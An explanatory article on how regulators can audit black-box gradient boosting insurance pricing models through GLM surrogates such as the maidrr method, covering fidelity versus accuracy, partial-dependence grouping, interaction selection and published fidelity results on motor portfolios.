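# Auditing a Black-Box Model Through a GLM Surrogate: What It Can Tell a Regulator and Where It Fails

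## What is a surrogate, and what would a supervisor want it to prove?

A surrogate is a simple model built to imitate or stand in for a complicated one. A motor insurer might set its premiums with a gradient boosting machine (GBM), which adds up many small decision trees, often more than a thousand. Nobody can follow that many trees by eye. So when the supervisor, the public authority that checks the firm's models, asks how the premiums are calculated, the insurer hands over a table of coefficients from a generalized linear model (GLM). The table lists a number for each age band, region and type of vehicle, and anyone with a calculator can work out a price from it. But the price a customer pays still comes from the GBM. How much the supervisor can learn about that price from the table depends on how closely the two models agree, and for which customers.

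The insurer has reasons for using both a GBM and a GLM. GBMs are the de facto benchmark for predictive performance on tabular insurance data, according to *Tab-TRM* (2026), a paper on neural networks for insurance pricing. Regulators know GLMs, which made up the majority of predictive models in American car and home insurance rating plans according to *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators coordinate their work. Regulators also find models difficult to review, so a familiar table suits them as well as the insurer. Kuo and Lupton (2020), in *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, cite a 2017 survey in which state regulators most often blamed this difficulty on the complexity of filings, or on their own lack of resources or expertise.

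The insurer's GBM is a black box, a term with two senses. Dupont (2022), in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*, a report for the French banking and insurance supervisor, first applies it to a model when an observer can see its inputs and outputs but not its workings. By extension, it also covers a model that is open to inspection but too complex to understand. The GBM is a black box to the insurer's own actuaries in this wider sense, and it may be one to the supervisor in both. One can write down the formula behind a neural network's prediction, as Kuo and Lupton point out, but a person can't reason with it.

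### How to read a GLM

A GLM adds up one contribution per input and passes the sum through a fixed function. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, introduced maidrr, the best-documented procedure for turning a black box into a GLM. They illustrate the idea with a model of investment returns that has two inputs, the type of asset and the length of the investment:

expected return (%) = 2 + 4 (if the asset is a stock) + 3 (if the term is long)

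The 2 is the return on the base case, a short-term bond. Two inputs with two values each make four combinations, so four rows contain the entire model:

| Asset | Term | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | Short | 2% |
| Bond | Long | 5% |
| Stock | Short | 6% |
| Stock | Long | 9% |

Insurers usually predict the number of claims. The fixed function is then the exponential, so the contributions multiply instead of add. In the GLM that Henckaerts and colleagues built for a Norwegian motor portfolio, the model predicts 0.09 claims a year for the base case, an older man in a middling region with no limit on how far he may drive. A limit of 8,000 kilometres multiplies that figure by 0.47, and being young multiplies it by 1.09. The model therefore predicts about 0.046 claims a year for a young man with the 8,000-kilometre limit.

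In a model of this form, the distance limit has the same proportional effect at every age. If the true effect differs between young and old drivers, there is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A GLM contains interactions only where the modeller specifies them, as *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) notes in comparing GLMs with neural networks. The Norwegian GLM has one, which lowers the prediction by 8% for certain combinations of distance limit and region. A GBM picks up interactions as it grows its trees, without the modeller specifying them.

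Researchers disagree about how readable a GLM remains as it grows. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey with an insurance application, says that the coefficients alone are enough to understand a GLM without interactions. Kuo and Lupton warn that a GLM becomes harder to understand as predictors, squared terms and interactions are added, until many people would call it a black box. Henckaerts and colleagues do not see complexity as a major concern, because a GLM whose inputs are all categories still fits in a table of fixed size. The two positions concern different tasks, since it is easy to look up one driver in a very long table but may be hard to see from it how the model behaves as a whole.

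### Fidelity and accuracy

*Surrogate Models*, an article from the Society of Actuaries (SOA), describes the usual way to build a surrogate. The modeller trains a black box on real data, records its predictions on a dataset, and then trains a readable model with those predictions as the target. Training a simpler model on a more complex model's predictions is called distillation. It began as a way to save computing power by moving what a large, slow model had learned into a small, fast one. Bucilă and colleagues called it model compression in 2006, Ba and Caruana worked on "mimic learning" in 2014, and Hinton and colleagues published on distillation in 2015. Researchers studying explanation then adopted the method to produce a readable model instead of a fast one. A global surrogate covers a whole dataset, as the insurer's table does, while a local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood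 of a single case.

Maidrr uses the GBM's partial dependence (the average prediction when one input is set to a chosen value for everybody and all else stays as it is) to decide which values of an input to merge into one category. It then fits the GLM to the real claims rather than to the GBM's predictions, so it is not distillation in the strict sense. A coefficient in a maidrr table thus estimates how claims differ between categories derived from the GBM. Where a coefficient departs from the GBM's behaviour, a supervisor can't tell from the table alone whether the GLM has missed something the GBM does or whether fitting to the claims has kept it from reproducing one of the GBM's errors.

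Two yardsticks are in play, and they are easy to mix up. Accuracy is how closely a model's predictions match what really happened. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's predictions match the black box's predictions, whatever happened. The usual measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. With s for the surrogate's prediction and b for the black box's, summed over all policyholders:

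R² = 1 − Σ(s − b)² / Σ(b − average b)²

An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the black box's predictions perfectly. The formula doesn't use actual claims, so a higher R² doesn't always come with a smaller loss of accuracy in predicting them. On an Australian portfolio, the GLM that Henckaerts and colleagues built had an R² of 0.86, and its error in predicting claims was only 0.10% larger than the GBM's. On a French portfolio, the R² was higher, at 0.91, but the error was 1.80% larger than the GBM's.

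A surrogate can have high fidelity even when the GBM's prices are wrong. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce its target's errors and spurious relationships, so one has to assess fidelity and real-world accuracy separately. If the GBM overcharges young drivers in one town because of a few freak claims, a perfect surrogate reproduces the same overcharge. Conversely, a surrogate that predicts claims well may still be a poor guide to what the GBM charges.

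Fidelity also depends on the cases used to measure it. Burger fitted local surrogates to a small neural network around 50 chosen points and measured the average squared gap between the two models' probabilities. The gap was 0.054 over the full neighbourhoods but 0.109 close to the points that the surrogates were meant to explain. The data were synthetic, but the same problem can arise with any surrogate. An overall score weights each region by the number of cases in it, so good agreement on common cases can hide poor agreement on rare ones.

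Two models can make nearly the same predictions for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that matching predictions did not imply matching attributions, meaning the credit given to each part of the input. The same could happen in car insurance, where a vehicle's weight, value, top speed and horsepower rise together. One model may rely on horsepower and another on weight, and their prices will hardly differ except for unusual cars, such as light, powerful ones.

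### Replacement or report

A GLM surrogate can serve two different purposes, and much of the confusion about what it shows comes from failing to distinguish them. In the first, the GLM replaces the black-box GBM in production. The insurer uses the GBM to help build the GLM, then charges customers what the GLM predicts. The supervisor reviews the GLM as the actual pricing model. Fidelity, meaning how closely the GLM reproduces the GBM's behaviour, is mainly the insurer's concern. Henckaerts and colleagues designed maidrr for this purpose and say they aim to put the surrogate into production. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) uses their method to turn a neural network into a GLM.

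In the second arrangement, used in the opening example, the black box stays in production and the GLM only describes it. This arrangement raises most of the difficulties for a supervisor. Every statement read from the GLM's table must also be shown to hold for the GBM, and it can hold for most customers but fail for some. If a GLM predicts claims almost as well as a GBM, that is a good reason to deploy the GLM in its place, but a supervisor learns little from this about what the GBM predicts for a particular driver.

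Surrogates already serve as reports on black-box models. In 2021 the French supervisor invited teams to explain credit-default models from four banks. The teams could only send in applicants' details and receive predictions, and they often turned to global surrogates. Dupont found this somewhat surprising, because training a surrogate takes many queries and gains little if the black box is simple. Dupont's explanation was that the teams had difficulty telling what kind of model they faced. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models of stroke outcomes through queries alone. The surrogates it wrote reached an average R² of 0.976, against 0.959 for a conventional surrogate of the kind an analyst would fit. But they were also three times as long, with a median of 128 terms against 42, which is a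 lot for a person to take in.

An outsider built the surrogate in both of these exercises. The motor insurer builds its own, chooses the data to score it on, and decides which version to hand over, so the supervisor has to check the reported fidelity as well as the table.

### Six claims to certify

Certifying a claim here means supporting it with a margin of error and evidence that the supervisor can check, which is a higher bar than explaining. ACPR (2020), a discussion paper from the French supervisor, ranks explanations on four levels: observation, justification, approximation and replication. A surrogate is an approximation. Only replication is meant to prove that an algorithm works correctly, and it requires examining the source code, the datasets and the model's parameters. An approximation can still support a narrower claim if someone has measured its error for that claim. This caution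 is warranted because FSI's *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading results among the known limitations of explanation techniques.

Kuo and Lupton ask three questions about a pricing model: which inputs matter most, how the prediction changes on average as one input changes, and how each characteristic contributes to one policyholder's result. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), guidance for state regulators who review GBMs and similar models, has a much longer list. Most of what these regulators ask can be reduced to six claims.

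1. **The average effect of each input.** An insurer might claim that predicted costs fall, on average, as a car gets older. NAIC suggests at least one plot for every input, with a reason why its shape makes sense. In the example that Kuo and Lupton give, cost falls until a car is about 18 years old and then appears to rise, on the strength of very few cars. A GLM table is already a list of effects, so this is the claim that it seems best placed to support.

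2. **Which inputs the model uses.** A missing row in the GLM is weak evidence that the GBM ignores an input. For a Belgian portfolio, maidrr dropped the policyholder's sex from the GLM because its effect in the GBM was so small. The GBM had taken sex as an input all the same.

3. **What a given person is charged or refused.** NAIC asks for documentation from which a regulator can reproduce the rate for any theoretical customer. For an invented high-risk driver in the Belgian portfolio, the GBM that Henckaerts and colleagues trained predicted 0.285 claims a year and their GLM 0.386, about 36% more, although the GLM's R² on that portfolio was 0.94. In lending, where a score decides between yes and no, a far smaller gap is enough to turn an approval into a refusal.

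4. **How groups are treated.** Leaving sex or race out of the inputs doesn't settle this, because a permitted input may be a proxy, one that carries information about the protected characteristic. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, recall the Apple Card case of 2019: gender was not an explicit input, and yet women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles.

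5. **Behaviour on unfamiliar cases.** Sooner or later somebody insures a make of car that was absent from the training data. NAIC wants the modeller to specify what the model does then. Dupont leaves open whether an explanation must remain valid in regions that nobody has observed, and notes that the teams in the French exercise neglected the methods that single out thinly populated areas.

6. **That the model described is the one in use.** Insurers adjust a model's output before it becomes a tariff, and they retrain models. NAIC asks for support for every adjustment between the model and the filed rates, along with a record of versions. ACPR observes that retraining can change the decision on identical inputs, and advises firms to archive each version that they put into production. Fidelity is no help with this claim: a surrogate may match a GBM perfectly even though the insurer stopped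 using that GBM months ago.

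## How is a GLM surrogate built from partial dependence?

The maidrr method uses the black box to form the categories in the final table, then calculates the table's numbers from the real claims. Henckaerts and colleagues released it as a package for R, a programming language for statistics, so anyone can compare the published description with the code.

### Averaging the predictions

The first step is to compute the partial dependence of every input. For input j and a chosen value v:

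PD_j(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, the other inputs of policyholder i)

Here f is the black box's prediction and the sum runs over all n policyholders. To get the partial dependence at age 18, the modeller sets every policyholder's age to 18, leaves their cars and regions unchanged, and averages the black box's predictions. The modeller then repeats this for 19, 20 and so on up to the oldest age in the data.

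The guide that comes with maidrr calculates the partial dependence on age for a demonstration GBM and 163,210 Belgian policyholders. The average prediction is 0.184 claims a year when every policyholder's age is set to 18, 0.173 at 21 and 0.158 at 27. Only 16 of these policyholders were actually 18, so the first figure is almost entirely an average over people of other ages. The portfolio has 78 different ages, so using every policyholder takes about 12.7 million predictions for this one input. The package can average over a random sample instead.

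This step uses only the black box's predictions, so it works for a neural network as well as for a GBM. An outsider with query access could also carry it out, given a realistic set of policyholders to average over. However, an average can hide opposite effects in different groups.

### Merging values with similar averages

A GLM with 78 rows for age would be tedious to read, and many of the rows would be based on only a few claims. Maidrr merges values whose partial dependence is similar. It merges only neighbouring values of an ordered input, such as age, but can merge any two values of an unordered input, such as make of car. Henckaerts and colleagues used this method to reduce 80 Belgian postal regions to 10 groups and 41 makes of car to 11, with Mazda and Jeep in the riskiest group.

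For a given number of groups, the software uses an algorithm that Wang and Song published in 2011 to find the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between each value's partial dependence and its group's average. To split 78 ages into five groups, the algorithm considers every age at which the last group could begin. For each one, it looks up the best split of the younger ages into four groups, which it has already computed from the best splits into three. The algorithm always finds the optimal grouping and gives the same result on every run. K-means, the classical method for such problems, guarantees neither. Using the 2011 algorithm therefore removes one source of disagreement when a supervisor repeats the exercise.

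The number of groups, k, comes from a penalised loss, which the software computes for each k up to a maximum of 15:

loss = Σ w_q (PD_q − average of its group)² + λ log₁₀(k)

The weight w_q is the share of policyholders with value q. The first term measures how much detail the merging removes, and the second is a penalty that grows with the number of groups. The parameter λ (lambda) sets the size of this penalty. The same λ can be used for all inputs because every partial dependence is on the scale of the predictions.

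A small invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose there are three age bands:

| Age band | Partial dependence | Share of policyholders |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.20 | 10% |
| Middle | 0.11 | 40% |
| Old | 0.10 | 50% |

With λ = 0.001, two groups give the lowest loss. Three groups reproduce the partial dependence exactly, so their loss is only the penalty, 0.001 × 0.477, or 0.00048. The best two-group split puts middle and old together. Their simple average is 0.105, and each band is off by 0.005, so the error is 0.9 × 0.005² = 0.00002. The penalty adds 0.001 × 0.301, for a total of 0.00032. A single group has an average of 0.137 and no penalty, since the logarithm of 1 is 0, but its error is 0.00136.

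| Number of groups | Error | Loss at λ = 0.001 | Loss at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 | 0.00048 | 0.00477 |
| Two | 0.00002 | **0.00032** | 0.00303 |
| One | 0.00136 | 0.00136 | **0.00136** |

At λ = 0.01 the best grouping puts everyone in the same age category, so a coefficient would have nothing to distinguish and maidrr removes age from the model. Yet the black box's average prediction for the young is still about twice that for everyone else. A missing row can therefore mean either that λ was high or that the black box hardly uses the input. In this example age disappears once λ passes about 0.0044. Henckaerts and colleagues arrived at much lower values for their six portfolios, from 0.00000013 to 0.00016, and five of the six would keep all three age bands in this example separate.

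The grouping script, *R/group_pd.R*, differs from this arithmetic only in weighting each group's average by the number of policyholders, which lowers the single group's error to 0.00084. The weighting does not change which grouping is best at either value of λ.

The script that picks the number of groups, *R/optimal_ngroups.R*, weights the errors by population, as in the formula. The search for the group boundaries does not use these weights, so an age with 16 policyholders counts as much as an age with 3,000. Because the package's guide prints the loss without any weights, an auditor who wants to reproduce a grouping should work from the code.

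Lindholm and Palmquist (2024) argue in *Black-box guided generalised linear model building with non-life pricing applications* that if partial dependence rises or falls steadily with an input, the modeller could just as well cut the input into equal-sized slices without using a black box. They say the same of maidrr, but this seems a little too strong, because maidrr makes its groups narrow where the curve is steep and wide where it is flat, which equal-sized slices would not do.

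### Choosing the interactions

Maidrr also looks for interactions, such as an extra surcharge for young drivers of powerful cars, among pairs of inputs that remain after the grouping. The grouping removes any input with a flat average effect, even if it matters in combination with another.

To rank the pairs, maidrr uses the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu proposed in 2008. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, a paper on another R package for explaining black boxes, write it as a ratio:

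H² = Σ (pure interaction)² / Σ (combined effect of the two inputs)²

Both sums run over the policyholders. The combined effect is the partial dependence for the two inputs set together, measured from its average. The pure interaction is what remains of it after subtracting the effect of each input alone. Take another invented case, with four equally common combinations:

| | Low power | High power |
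|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Young | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The overall average is 0.15. Youth adds 0.04 and high power adds 0.03, so without an interaction, the prediction for young drivers of powerful cars would be 0.22. The black box predicts 0.24, and the interaction accounts for the extra 0.02. In the other three cells, the sum of the separate effects is also 0.02 above or below the black box's prediction. H² divides the sum of these squared differences by the sum of the four predictions' squared deviations from the average. This gives 4 × 0.02² / (0.05² + 0.03² + 0.01² + 0.09²), or 0.14, so about 14% of the variation in the combined effect comes from the interaction.

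Maidrr orders the pairs from strongest to weakest and keeps the smallest set whose H-statistics add up to more than a chosen fraction of the total. Henckaerts and colleagues set this fraction to 50%, while the package's default is 75%. In the Belgian demonstration, the six remaining inputs formed 15 pairs, of which four were kept. The software then groups the cells of each selected pair by their pure interaction, using the same algorithm with a second λ. In the tuning script, *R/autotune.R*, the interactions enter the final model only if they reduce its error in predicting claims.

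### Fitting the GLM and tuning λ

Each input is now a set of categories, and the modeller fits an ordinary GLM with the actual number of claims as the target. This fit does not use the black box, and the black box's partial dependence values do not appear in the finished table. Lindholm and Palmquist, who use the same idea, point out that the exact level of these values hardly matters, only where they change.

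The choice of λ depends on the claims as well. The software tries a range of values by five-fold cross-validation. For each λ it forms the groups, divides the policyholders into five parts, fits the GLM to four of them and predicts claims in the fifth, until every part has had its turn. It scores the predictions with the Poisson deviance, a standard error measure for counts:

D = (2/n) Σ [ y ln(y/ŷ) − (y − ŷ) ]

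Here y is the number of claims a policyholder filed and ŷ is the GLM's prediction. The formula does not use the black box's prediction. The λ with the lowest average error is selected, first for the single inputs and then for the interactions.

This procedure has two weaknesses. One is that the software computes the partial dependence once, before it divides the data, from a black box that was normally trained on all the claims. The held-out fifth has therefore already influenced the categories, so the cross-validated error is probably slightly too low. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* avoids this by keeping back a test set that isn't used to build either model.

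The second is that different values of λ can have almost the same error. The Belgian demonstration lists its ten best settings with their error on one of the five parts, which is 0.534 to three decimals for all ten. The best setting excludes the policyholder's sex and whether the car belongs to a fleet. The sixth-best also excludes the level of coverage, while the ninth-best includes all three. A very small difference in error therefore determined whether the final table has a row for sex.

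### The Norwegian table

The smallest published surrogate, from the Norwegian motor portfolio, condenses a GBM of 793 trees into 12 numbers. One of these is the claim rate for the base case, 0.09 claims a year for an older man with no distance limit. Taking the exponential of a coefficient and subtracting 1 converts it to a percentage.

| Input | Category | Coefficient | Change in predicted claims |
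|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | 0.54 | +72% |
| Age | Young | 0.09 | +9% |
| Distance limit | 8,000 km | −0.76 | −53% |
| | 12,000 km | −0.62 | −46% |
| | 16,000 km | −0.51 | −40% |
| | 20,000 km | −0.33 | −28% |
| | 30,000 km | −0.20 | −18% |
| Region | Low− and Low+ | −0.17 | −16% |
| | Medium− | −0.05 | −5% |
| | High+ | 0.23 | +26% |
| Distance limit and region | Limit of 16,000 km or less in High+, or no limit in Low−, Low+ or Medium− | −0.08 | −8% |

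The region rows show that the grouping merged Low− with Low+, and Medium+ with High− to form the base category. All six distance limits remain separate. The interaction corrects for people who have the riskiest value of one input and a low-risk value of the other.

The surrogate's prediction for a young man in the High+ region with a limit of 16,000 km is 0.09 × 1.09 × 0.60 × 1.26 × 0.92, or about 0.068. The full decision table, which uses unrounded coefficients, gives 0.0689. Without the limit, his figure would be 0.1245. There are 96 such combinations, so the entire model fits on a few pages.

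The largest surcharge in the table is the 72% for women. Henckaerts and colleagues note that EU rules have barred gender as a rating factor in commercial tariffs since 2012. A supervisor could quickly spot such a row. But if the GBM remained in use, the 72% would measure how much more often the women in this portfolio filed claims than comparable men, not how the GBM treats them.

### What the claims do to the coefficients

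The three age bands can show how much the two quantities may differ. The black box's average prediction for young drivers was 0.20 claims a year. Suppose they actually filed 0.16. A GLM fitted to the claims with age as its only input gives each category its observed average, so its table shows 0.16 for young drivers. If the insurer charges what the black box predicts, it bills them for 0.20.

Something more extreme happens in the Belgian demonstration. Its tuned GLM has 11 categories for the power of the car, and the multipliers for the most powerful cars jump about:

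| Power of the car | Multiplier, against a car of 45 to 66 |
|---|---|
| 141–170 | 1.4 |
| 173–180 | 4.9 |
| 183–184 | 0.7 |
| 190 | 0.0001 |
| 191–243 | 2.8 |

Taken at face value, and leaving interactions aside, this estimate implies that an otherwise ordinary driver of a car with a power of exactly 190 would have one accident in about 100,000 years. The category probably holds very few cars, none of which had a claim, so the fit pushes the prediction towards zero. So small a group has little effect on the cross-validation results. The GBM is unlikely to make the same jumps, because a sum of many small trees moves only a little towards any single oddity in the data. In the GBM that Henckaerts and colleagues trained for their own study of this portfolio, claim risk simply rises with power. Here the GBM determined the narrow category, but the extreme estimate came from the claims data, so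 a supervisor who read the row as a report on the GBM would be badly misled. The demonstration uses settings that its documentation calls rather arbitrary, and a careful insurer would probably merge such a group by hand.

The package also gives a 95% confidence interval for each contribution. These intervals treat the categories as fixed and describe the uncertainty about how claims differ between them. They aren't margins of error for the black box's behavior, and a supervisor can't use them to certify anything about it.

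### Other ways of using the curves

The R package xspliner keeps more of the black box in the final model. It takes the partial dependence curve of an input, smooths it with a spline (a chain of short polynomial pieces), and uses the smoothed curve as an input to a GLM, which it fits to the real outcomes. An example in its guide uses Boston house prices, with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) as the black box. In the fitted GLM, the forest's smoothed curve for air pollution has a coefficient of 1.32.

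The coefficient of 1.32 can be read as a measure of disagreement between the forest's curve and the actual prices. A coefficient of 1 would leave the curve unchanged, while 1.32 stretches it by about a third to fit the prices. The standard error is 0.16, so the coefficient is about two standard errors above 1. Part of the stretch may come from the other two inputs, which enter as straight lines. Maidrr provides no comparable number because it discards the curve's level once it has created the categories. The xspliner guide suggests that the GLM is a good interpretation of the black box if it performs about as well, but this tests the GLM's accuracy rather than its fidelity to the black box.

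*Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* groups values by partial dependence just as maidrr does, and then selects the inputs differently. It fits GLMs for all combinations of the grouped inputs and chooses the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = (number of coefficients) × ln(n) − 2 ln(likelihood of the observed claims)

On a portfolio the size of the Belgian one, an extra coefficient has to raise the log-likelihood by about 6 to be included. The criterion is again based on claims. The selected GLM for the Belgian portfolio included sex, which maidrr had dropped. The two studies started from different black boxes (this one added a neural network's corrections to a GBM), so the selection rule may not be the only reason for the difference.

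Lindholm and Palmquist put the most emphasis on accuracy. They state that they aim for the best possible GLM rather than fidelity to the black box. They divide each input into categories according to its partial dependence, then use a regression tree fitted to the claims to merge categories that don't help predict them. They fit the final GLM with a lasso penalty, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero. Their merging ignores order, so the youngest and oldest drivers could end up in the same category.

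They present maidrr as the method that aims at fidelity, which is half right. For a fixed λ, maidrr forms its groups only by closeness to the black box's curves, but it chooses λ and the coefficients by closeness to the claims data. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, describe both methods as distilling knowledge from a black box into a GLM. For maidrr, that knowledge is where to draw the lines between categories and which interactions to try.

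### Training on the predictions instead

The standard surrogate is fitted to the black box's own predictions. Asashiba and colleagues fit one whose form is close to maidrr's, a sum of one function per input and, optionally, one per pair of inputs. Their software picks the functions that minimise the squared difference between this sum and the black box's predictions, so the fit directly maximises fidelity on the data at hand and does not use the real claims. They call the fraction of the variation left unexplained, 1 − R², the uninterpreted variation ratio.

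*Faithful to What?* (2025) compares the two targets by training a neural network and two linear models on each of its datasets, one of which covers medical insurance costs. One linear model was fitted to the real outcomes and the other to the network's output. The paper concludes that a surrogate's fidelity reflects its agreement with the learned model, not how well it captures the structure in the data that matters for the task. This limitation matters more to someone who wants to predict medical costs than to a supervisor who wants to know what the network does.

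Henckaerts and colleagues also trained two surrogates on their GBM's predictions, a linear model with the raw inputs and a decision tree at most four levels deep. Their GLM had a higher R² than either on five of the six portfolios, although it was fitted to the claims. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because the models also differ in form. Only the GLM had both fine-grained categories and explicit interactions. A fair test would fit two GLMs with these same categories, one to the claims and one to the GBM's predictions. On the data and error measure used in the fitting, the second would match the GBM at least as closely as the first, because the first GLM's coefficients are among its possible fits.

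Exact agreement is possible too, at least for models made of trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any boosted model or random forest can be compiled into a single decision tree that makes identical predictions for every input. Their method finds the smallest such tree, but even that may be far too large to read.

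Changing the target in maidrr would be simple in principle. The tuning function takes the name of the target column as an argument, and *R/autotune.R* uses that column both to fit the GLM and to score each λ. An auditor could put the GBM's predictions in that column in place of the claims. Each coefficient would then estimate how the GBM's predictions differ between categories, and the auditor could build the table from policy records and query access, without the insurer's claims data.

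## How closely do published surrogates match their models?

Henckaerts and colleagues tested maidrr on six motor portfolios. For each, they trained a GBM, built a GLM from it, and compared the two models' predictions. The R² ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.90. They scored their two simpler surrogates, the linear model and the four-level decision tree, the same way.

| Portfolio | Policyholders | Inputs | R² of GLM | R² of linear model | R² of tree | Extra error of GLM in predicting claims |
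|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 183,999 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.03% |
| Belgian | 163,210 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.49% |
| French (pricingame) | 99,859 | 19 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.48% |
| French (freMPL) | 137,254 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.80% |
| Australian | 67,856 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.10% |
| French (freMTPL) | 677,925 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.92% |
| Mean | | | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.64% |

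The last column gives the GLM's accuracy loss, which is the percentage by which its Poisson deviance exceeds the GBM's. The mean loss was 4.79% for the linear model and 1.97% for the tree, so the GLM did clearly better than both.

The Norwegian score is less impressive than it looks because the portfolio has only 144 combinations of two sexes, two age bands, six distance limits and six regions. For a full year of cover, the GBM can therefore give at most 144 different predictions, despite its 793 trees. A supervisor could obtain all of them with 144 queries and would not need a surrogate.

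The R² is lowest for freMTPL, the largest portfolio. The linear model reached only 0.30 there, while the tree nearly matched the GLM. Henckaerts and colleagues explain that the tree mainly models interactions and the linear model mainly models separate effects. The GBM for this portfolio therefore probably relies on interactions that the GLM only partly captures.

All six GBMs are also fairly simple. Their trees are two levels deep, so each tree can combine at most three inputs. The mean R² of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence about how well a GLM would match a more complex model.

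### Getting the order wrong

Henckaerts and colleagues report a second measure of fidelity, the average of two correlation coefficients. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of predictions follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the order in which the two models rank policyholders. The GLM's mean score was 0.95. Neither coefficient shows whether the surrogate's predictions are 20% too high for everybody, since the line stays straight and the order stays the same.

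The correlations are still useful alongside R². On the freMPL portfolio, the tree had an R² of 0.88 but an average correlation of only 0.75. R² can't exceed the square of Pearson's coefficient, so that coefficient must have been about 0.94 or more, and Spearman's must have been below 0.6. The tree reproduced the large differences between policyholders but ranked many of them poorly, partly because a four-level tree can give at most 16 different predictions.

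By the same calculation, Spearman's coefficient for the GLM on this portfolio is at most 0.88, although the R² was 0.91. A supervisor who wants to know which of two drivers pays more should therefore ask for the rank correlation separately.

### Scores on new customers

Scores computed on the data used to build the models can look better than they should. The doctoral thesis *Insurance pricing in the era of machine learning and telematics technology* (Henckaerts, 2021) presents the same scores for the six portfolios. It describes cross-validation for choosing the models' settings, but neither the thesis nor the preprint of the paper describes a separate test set.

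A GBM is flexible enough to fit some of the accidental patterns in its training data, so it looks more accurate on that data than it would be on new customers. The GLM's true accuracy loss may therefore be smaller than 0.64%. Fidelity could be higher or lower on new customers, but probably not by much if they resemble the old ones, except for rare kinds of customer, where both models learned from the same few accidents.

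Tuttar (2023) used held-out data in *Extending generalized linear models in insurance with machine learning techniques*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu. Tuttar trained a GBM of 691 trees on Latvian motor policies from the insurer If P&C, then used maidrr to derive a GLM with 15 inputs, 6 interactions and 156 parameters.

| Model | Poisson deviance on the test set |
|---|---|
| Same claim frequency for everybody | 0.11695 |
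| GBM | 0.11146 |
| maidrr GLM | 0.11149 |
| maidrr GLM without interactions | 0.11143 |

The GLM's error was 0.02% larger than the GBM's. Without interactions, it was slightly smaller, which Tuttar found odd and could not clearly explain.

However, these differences are a poor guide to prices. The model in the first row of the table, which predicts the same claim frequency for everybody, had an error only 4.9% larger than the GBM's. Most of the deviance comes from the randomness of accidents, which no model can predict, so two models can have almost the same deviance and still produce different prices for many people. Tuttar compared the models by deviance and by a measure of fit to the training data, neither of which measures fidelity.

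Tuttar also had to remove cases with missing values, which cut the test set from 294,777 cases to 241,020. The removed cases included some that the GLM could not score because their combination of inputs had not occurred in the training data. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the customers for whom a surrogate is most likely to fail.

The SOA article has a similar weakness. It trains a GLM on the predictions of XGBoost, a popular version of gradient boosting, for a French motor portfolio. The two models' average errors were nearly identical, and the article concludes that a GLM can replicate XGBoost's predictions. But an ordinary GLM, built without XGBoost, also had a similar root mean squared error, so this measure can't show that the surrogate has copied XGBoost.

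### Six invented drivers

Henckaerts and colleagues also compare their models on three artificial Belgian drivers. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* makes the same kind of comparison on three artificial French drivers. Its black box is the GBM with corrections from a neural network.

| Driver | Claims a year, black box | Claims a year, GLM | GLM compared with black box |
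|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian, high risk | 0.2847 | 0.3861 | 36% above |
| Belgian, medium risk | 0.1398 | 0.1231 | 12% below |
| Belgian, low risk | 0.0502 | 0.0413 | 18% below |
| French, high risk | 0.519 | 0.361 | 30% below |
| French, medium risk | 0.101 | 0.106 | 5% above |
| French, low risk | 0.021 | 0.020 | 5% below |

The high-risk Belgian driver is a 27-year-old woman from Brussels with a one-year-old diesel car and a high bonus-malus level, a rating based on past claims. An insurer multiplies the expected number of claims by the expected cost per claim, so a 36% gap in the number of claims becomes a 36% gap in the price if the cost per claim is the same.

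The Belgian GLM exaggerates the difference between the high-risk and low-risk drivers. It predicts about nine times as many claims for the high-risk driver, while the GBM predicts fewer than six times as many. This may be because the GLM multiplies a separate surcharge for each unfavourable characteristic, with only a few interactions to moderate the total. The French surrogate understates the risk of its high-risk driver, so a supervisor can't assume that GLM surrogates always overstate high risks.

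A surrogate can give the same reasons for a prediction as the original model and still predict a different amount. Henckaerts and colleagues explained the GBM's results with Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. They call the explanations of the two models very similar. For the high-risk Belgian driver, the Shapley values and the GLM's coefficients pointed to the same causes: Brussels, youth, the bonus-malus level and the new, powerful diesel car. A supervisor who compared only these reasons would have missed the 36% gap between the two models' predictions.

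The high-risk French driver is a 72-year-old living in Corsica, in an area with about 22,000 people per square kilometre. That density fits central Paris but no town in Corsica, so such a driver could hardly exist. Part of the 30% gap may therefore reflect how differently the two models predict for cases unlike their training data.

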